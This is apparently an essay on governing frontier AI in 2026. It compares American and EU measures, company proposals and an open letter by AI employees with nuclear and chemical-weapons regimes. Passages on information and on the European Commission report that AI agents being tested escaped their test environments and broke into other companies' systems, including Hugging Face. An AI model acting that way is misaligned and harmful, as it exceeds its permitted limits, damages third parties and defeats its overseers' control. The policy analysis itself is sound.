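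Genetic engineering offers a more hopeful example. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules in 1975. The pause held because a fairly small group of researchers agreed about the risks. Agreement was weaker by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. He had broken his country's rules and later went to prison for it. There was no such agreement about AI in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in its development, and even many of the signatories ignored the call.

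Vermeer treats these as alternative futures for AI, but several of them could apply to the same model at different times. The first company to train it needs scarce chips and a huge data centre, which governments can find. Once someone copies the weights, or a few years of efficiency gains make training easier, the same ability may be as hard to contain as an encryption algorithm. Chip controls would then delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it, and their value would depend on how governments used the extra time.

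### One agency or several

Some critics doubt that any single agency could govern AI. In March 2024, less than a year after Guterres backed the idea, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the search for one institutional solution had faded and that many people expected several overlapping bodies instead. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that one global agency could not deal with problems as varied as AI's or manage the competing priorities of the UN's members.

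This objection is strong against an agency for AI in general, but weaker against one with a narrow task such as checking the use of large clusters of chips. The IAEA, too, handles only part of the nuclear regime's work.

Belfield discusses a less intrusive alternative, an international AI organisation that would certify each country's regulation and leave the inspection of companies mostly to national authorities. It would be modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets standards for air travel. Governments could encourage compliance by refusing access to their markets. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such arrangements could make civilian AI much safer, but would not stop governments from racing to build military systems.

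## Companies, governments and scientists: AI compared with the nuclear case

Governments negotiating the nuclear rules were mostly bargaining over things that governments owned. In 1946, companies ran the American bomb plants as contractors, but the state owned the plants, the uranium and the bombs. Today's most capable AI models belong to companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists this among the differences that lead critics to doubt that nuclear institutions could work for AI.

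### The ownership objection

The law professor Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, makes this an argument about power. The research behind today's chatbots began in publicly funded universities, but in 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI index tracked. Outside the European Union, governments have hesitated to pass new laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. When they have tried existing laws, such as antitrust law, the companies' lawyers have outmatched theirs. Chesterman compares the companies to the East India Company, which had its own army and, by his account, controlled half of the world's trade in the early nineteenth century. He thinks today's firms have less economic power but arguably more political and cultural influence.

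Chesterman adds that international organisations are built for states. When the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on regulating AI in March 2024, it called on member states not to use systems that put human rights at undue risk, but merely encouraged companies to obey the law. Users have an interest in restraining the companies but almost no leverage over them. The companies could restrain themselves, but would lose money by doing so. In 2021 Chesterman was one of the writers who proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but five years later he saw no political appetite for anything so elaborate.

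After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Britain ended the East India Company's rule and took over its territories and armies. Chesterman, who uses this example, thinks a state could do the same to an AI company whose systems became essential to national security, though he saw no willingness to do so. In 1946, the US Congress made the government the only legal owner of fissile material. A government can therefore change who owns a technology if it is willing to accept the expense and the political consequences.

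The NPT's inspectors have worked in privately owned German and Japanese plants since the 1970s, because the two governments signed the treaty and then bound their companies by national law. An AI treaty could work the same way, and would need the consent of only a few governments to cover most of the leading developers.

Events at the UN in September 2026 also fit badly with the idea that companies are the main obstacle. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation and common standards for testing models, though this is weak evidence of what companies would accept, because a company risks little by asking for rules that its government has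 just refused.

The objection is strongest on information. In 1946 the American government had paid for the nuclear research and kept the records. The AI auditor Anna August writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that what outsiders learn about an AI system's failures generally depends on its builders' goodwill. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some OpenAI teams had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside knew. August wants governments to require registration of the most capable models before release, incident reports within a legal deadline, and independent audits that cover testing environments as well as finished products.

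### The American order on early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order in response. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose.

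Companies had influenced these terms. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The order also states that it should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. An article in Just Security points out that Trump could not have created a licensing system alone, because he would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress.

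### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government turned to export-control law. It sent Anthropic a directive that barred all foreign nationals from the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch the models off for everyone to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

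The two sides' accounts of the danger differ. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that the White House worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also said the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published nothing that would let anyone check which account was right.

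The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems in its models, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 26 June, without waiting for a directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although Altman had planned an open launch. News that the government had approved a wider release came on 8 July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a law. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos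 may have been legitimate, but he worries that officials could secretly favour one company over another, or demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so outsiders could not tell whether the directive was about safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes the same complaint and calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime.

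Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Some of the most capable open models are Chinese. Congress might also find open models hard to regulate. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to do so.

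### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has acted through a published law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

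The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can inspect a model that a company sells but not the experiment in which the model first does harm. August's proposal to audit testing environments would close that gap.

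### How near this comes to 1946

| Question | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | US measures on AI, 2026 | EU AI Act, since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technology? | The government | Companies | Companies |
| Can a company make the dangerous product without permission? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can officials stop its release? | Yes | In practice, yes | They can restrict it within the EU |
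| Who made the rules? | Congress, after public hearings | The president and his officials | EU legislators |
| Are the rules public? | Yes | The order is, but the framework is not | Yes |

The 1946 Act controlled production, but the 2026 measures apply mainly to finished models, and a company can still train any model it can afford. This matters because a dangerous model can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and a thief can copy its weights. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the government to take responsibility for the security of AI companies rather than leave it to the companies. That would bring the United States a little closer to its approach in 1946, when the government guarded the plants itself.

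The June directive most resembles the 1946 Act in its treatment of foreigners. The Act cut off British scientists who had helped build the bomb. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and the directive's ban on all foreign nationals presumably shut out the institute's staff too.

The 1954 Act is a closer precedent for what the American government seems to be moving towards. It let companies build and own reactors, but only with a licence. Congress had written that law, and reactor owners knew the rules before they spent money, whereas Anthropic had already released Fable to hundreds of millions of people when the letter arrived.

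The events of June 2026 counter one part of Chesterman's argument. An American AI company, despite its wealth, took its best product off the market within hours because its government told it to. But the directive applied to only one company's models and lasted 19 days. It would not have worked on a Chinese developer, or on a model that people had already downloaded.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

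Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* develops this into a framework for legislation, while warning against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". The Decoder lists some of its terms:

- Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months.
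- They would report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days.
- They would hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them.
- A rating and assignment system would stop them from picking the most lenient evaluator.
- Congress would override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict.

The fourth term is tougher than the nuclear equivalent in one respect, since a state under IAEA safeguards can refuse a particular inspector.

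Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside the companies, and lets the government block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The power to block training would be the largest step towards the 1946 approach to nuclear control, because it would apply before a dangerous model existed.

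The same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p₁ at the first place in a text, p₂ at the second and so on for N words, its perplexity is

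exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. A lower perplexity means the model predicts better. A limit on perplexity would apply to what the training achieved, so unlike a limit on FLOP, it would not become outdated as training got more efficient.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without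 making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan's objection seems right, and serious for any limit built on a single number. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent is equally useful for a bomb however it was enriched, but two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do.

Even with a perfect measure of ability, the companies would still have to decide how much is too much. The Geneva experts of 1958 had the same problem in deciding what size of explosion a test-ban network should detect. But they worked for governments that could sign a treaty, while OpenAI's plan would begin as a promise among competitors, with nobody to punish a company that broke it.

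### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that are meant to restrain an industry but end up serving its leading firms (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, although Axios notes that Altman and the heads of other AI companies had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

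The charge has some merit. Risk reports and evaluators cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they are a greater burden on the small one. Makers of open models would have particular trouble with a law that lets the government withdraw a model, because they cannot recall copies. The nuclear suppliers faced a similar accusation when their "restraint" on selling enrichment plants protected companies that already sold enriched uranium.

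But some of Amodei's terms would burden the leading companies most. A wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to whoever had the strongest new model, giving slower rivals time to catch up. Regulatory capture can also happen without a law. Under the unpublished framework, officials and companies settle terms in private, so outsiders can't see who gained. A statute would at least let competitors read the rules and challenge them in court.

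### Chemical companies and the inspection of their own plants

An industry can help to write inspection rules without making them ineffective, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspections of privately owned plants, because many ordinary products are made with the same chemicals as the weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink.

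The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade group, advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention for years, as did European and Japanese trade associations. In September 1989, company representatives met officials from more than 60 governments in Canberra and declared their support for a ban. Nuclear companies had no comparable role in the NPT talks.

From the late 1980s governments also held trial inspections, many at working chemical plants with the owners' cooperation. The trials showed that inspectors could check a plant's declared production against its equipment, records and samples without learning the details of its processes. They also showed that a careless visit could expose trade secrets, so the two sides had to agree in advance on what inspectors needed to see. Britain ran practice inspections at military sites and found that staff could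 usually cover sensitive equipment and still give inspectors enough access. The treaty's rules on confidential information and "managed access" drew on this experience, and the IAEA's Additional Protocol later adopted the same term. The trials tested cost and secrecy better than detection, since an owner who volunteers a plant probably isn't hiding anything in it.

Chemical companies had good reasons to help. They earned almost nothing from chemical weapons, so the ban cost them little, but badly designed inspections could have been expensive. The treaty also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the association lobbied in favour and warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

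AI companies have less reason to support limits on capable models, because these would restrict the product they most want to sell. Like the chemical industry, though, they have an interest in inspections that work without exposing their secrets. Trial inspections of data centres would show whether this is possible, and could be held without a treaty.

### The atomic scientists of 1945 and the AI employees of 2026

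On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. August describes this as a request for a mechanism that would make a future pause possible, and notes that managers at OpenAI and Anthropic joined the request.

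| Question | Atomic scientists, 1945 | AI employees, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed them? | Universities and companies under government contract | Private companies |
| How many took part? | 7 on the Franck committee, 70 on Szilard's petition | More than 1,100 |
| How did they reach the government? | Through officials until the war ended, then through Congress and the press | By open letter |
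| What did they ask for? | No surprise attack on Japan, then international control and a civilian commission | Tools for slowing automated AI development |

Franck and Szilard asked the government that paid for their work to restrain itself, and wartime secrecy kept them from appealing to anyone else. The AI employees are asking the government to restrain their employers and rival companies. They can ask publicly, and their bosses have called for something similar. This makes the letter safer to sign than Szilard's petition was, but people may also suspect the signatories of helping their companies get the rules those companies want.

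Their request is more modest than those made in 1945. They want governments to be able to slow AI development, but leave open whether and when they should. This may be why so many could agree on it, but it also makes it easy for politicians to approve of the idea and do nothing.

The companies still need their employees, which gives the employees bargaining power that the atomic scientists lost when the bomb was finished. That power will shrink if AI systems take over more of the research, a development the employees want to slow down, and the companies would then find it easier to ignore them.

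The atomic scientists had their greatest success in the autumn of 1945, when they had a bill to oppose and senators wanted authority over the subject. AI legislation had largely stalled in the United States by November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to change in January, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, because their leaders have called for a bill, though Trump may well resist it.
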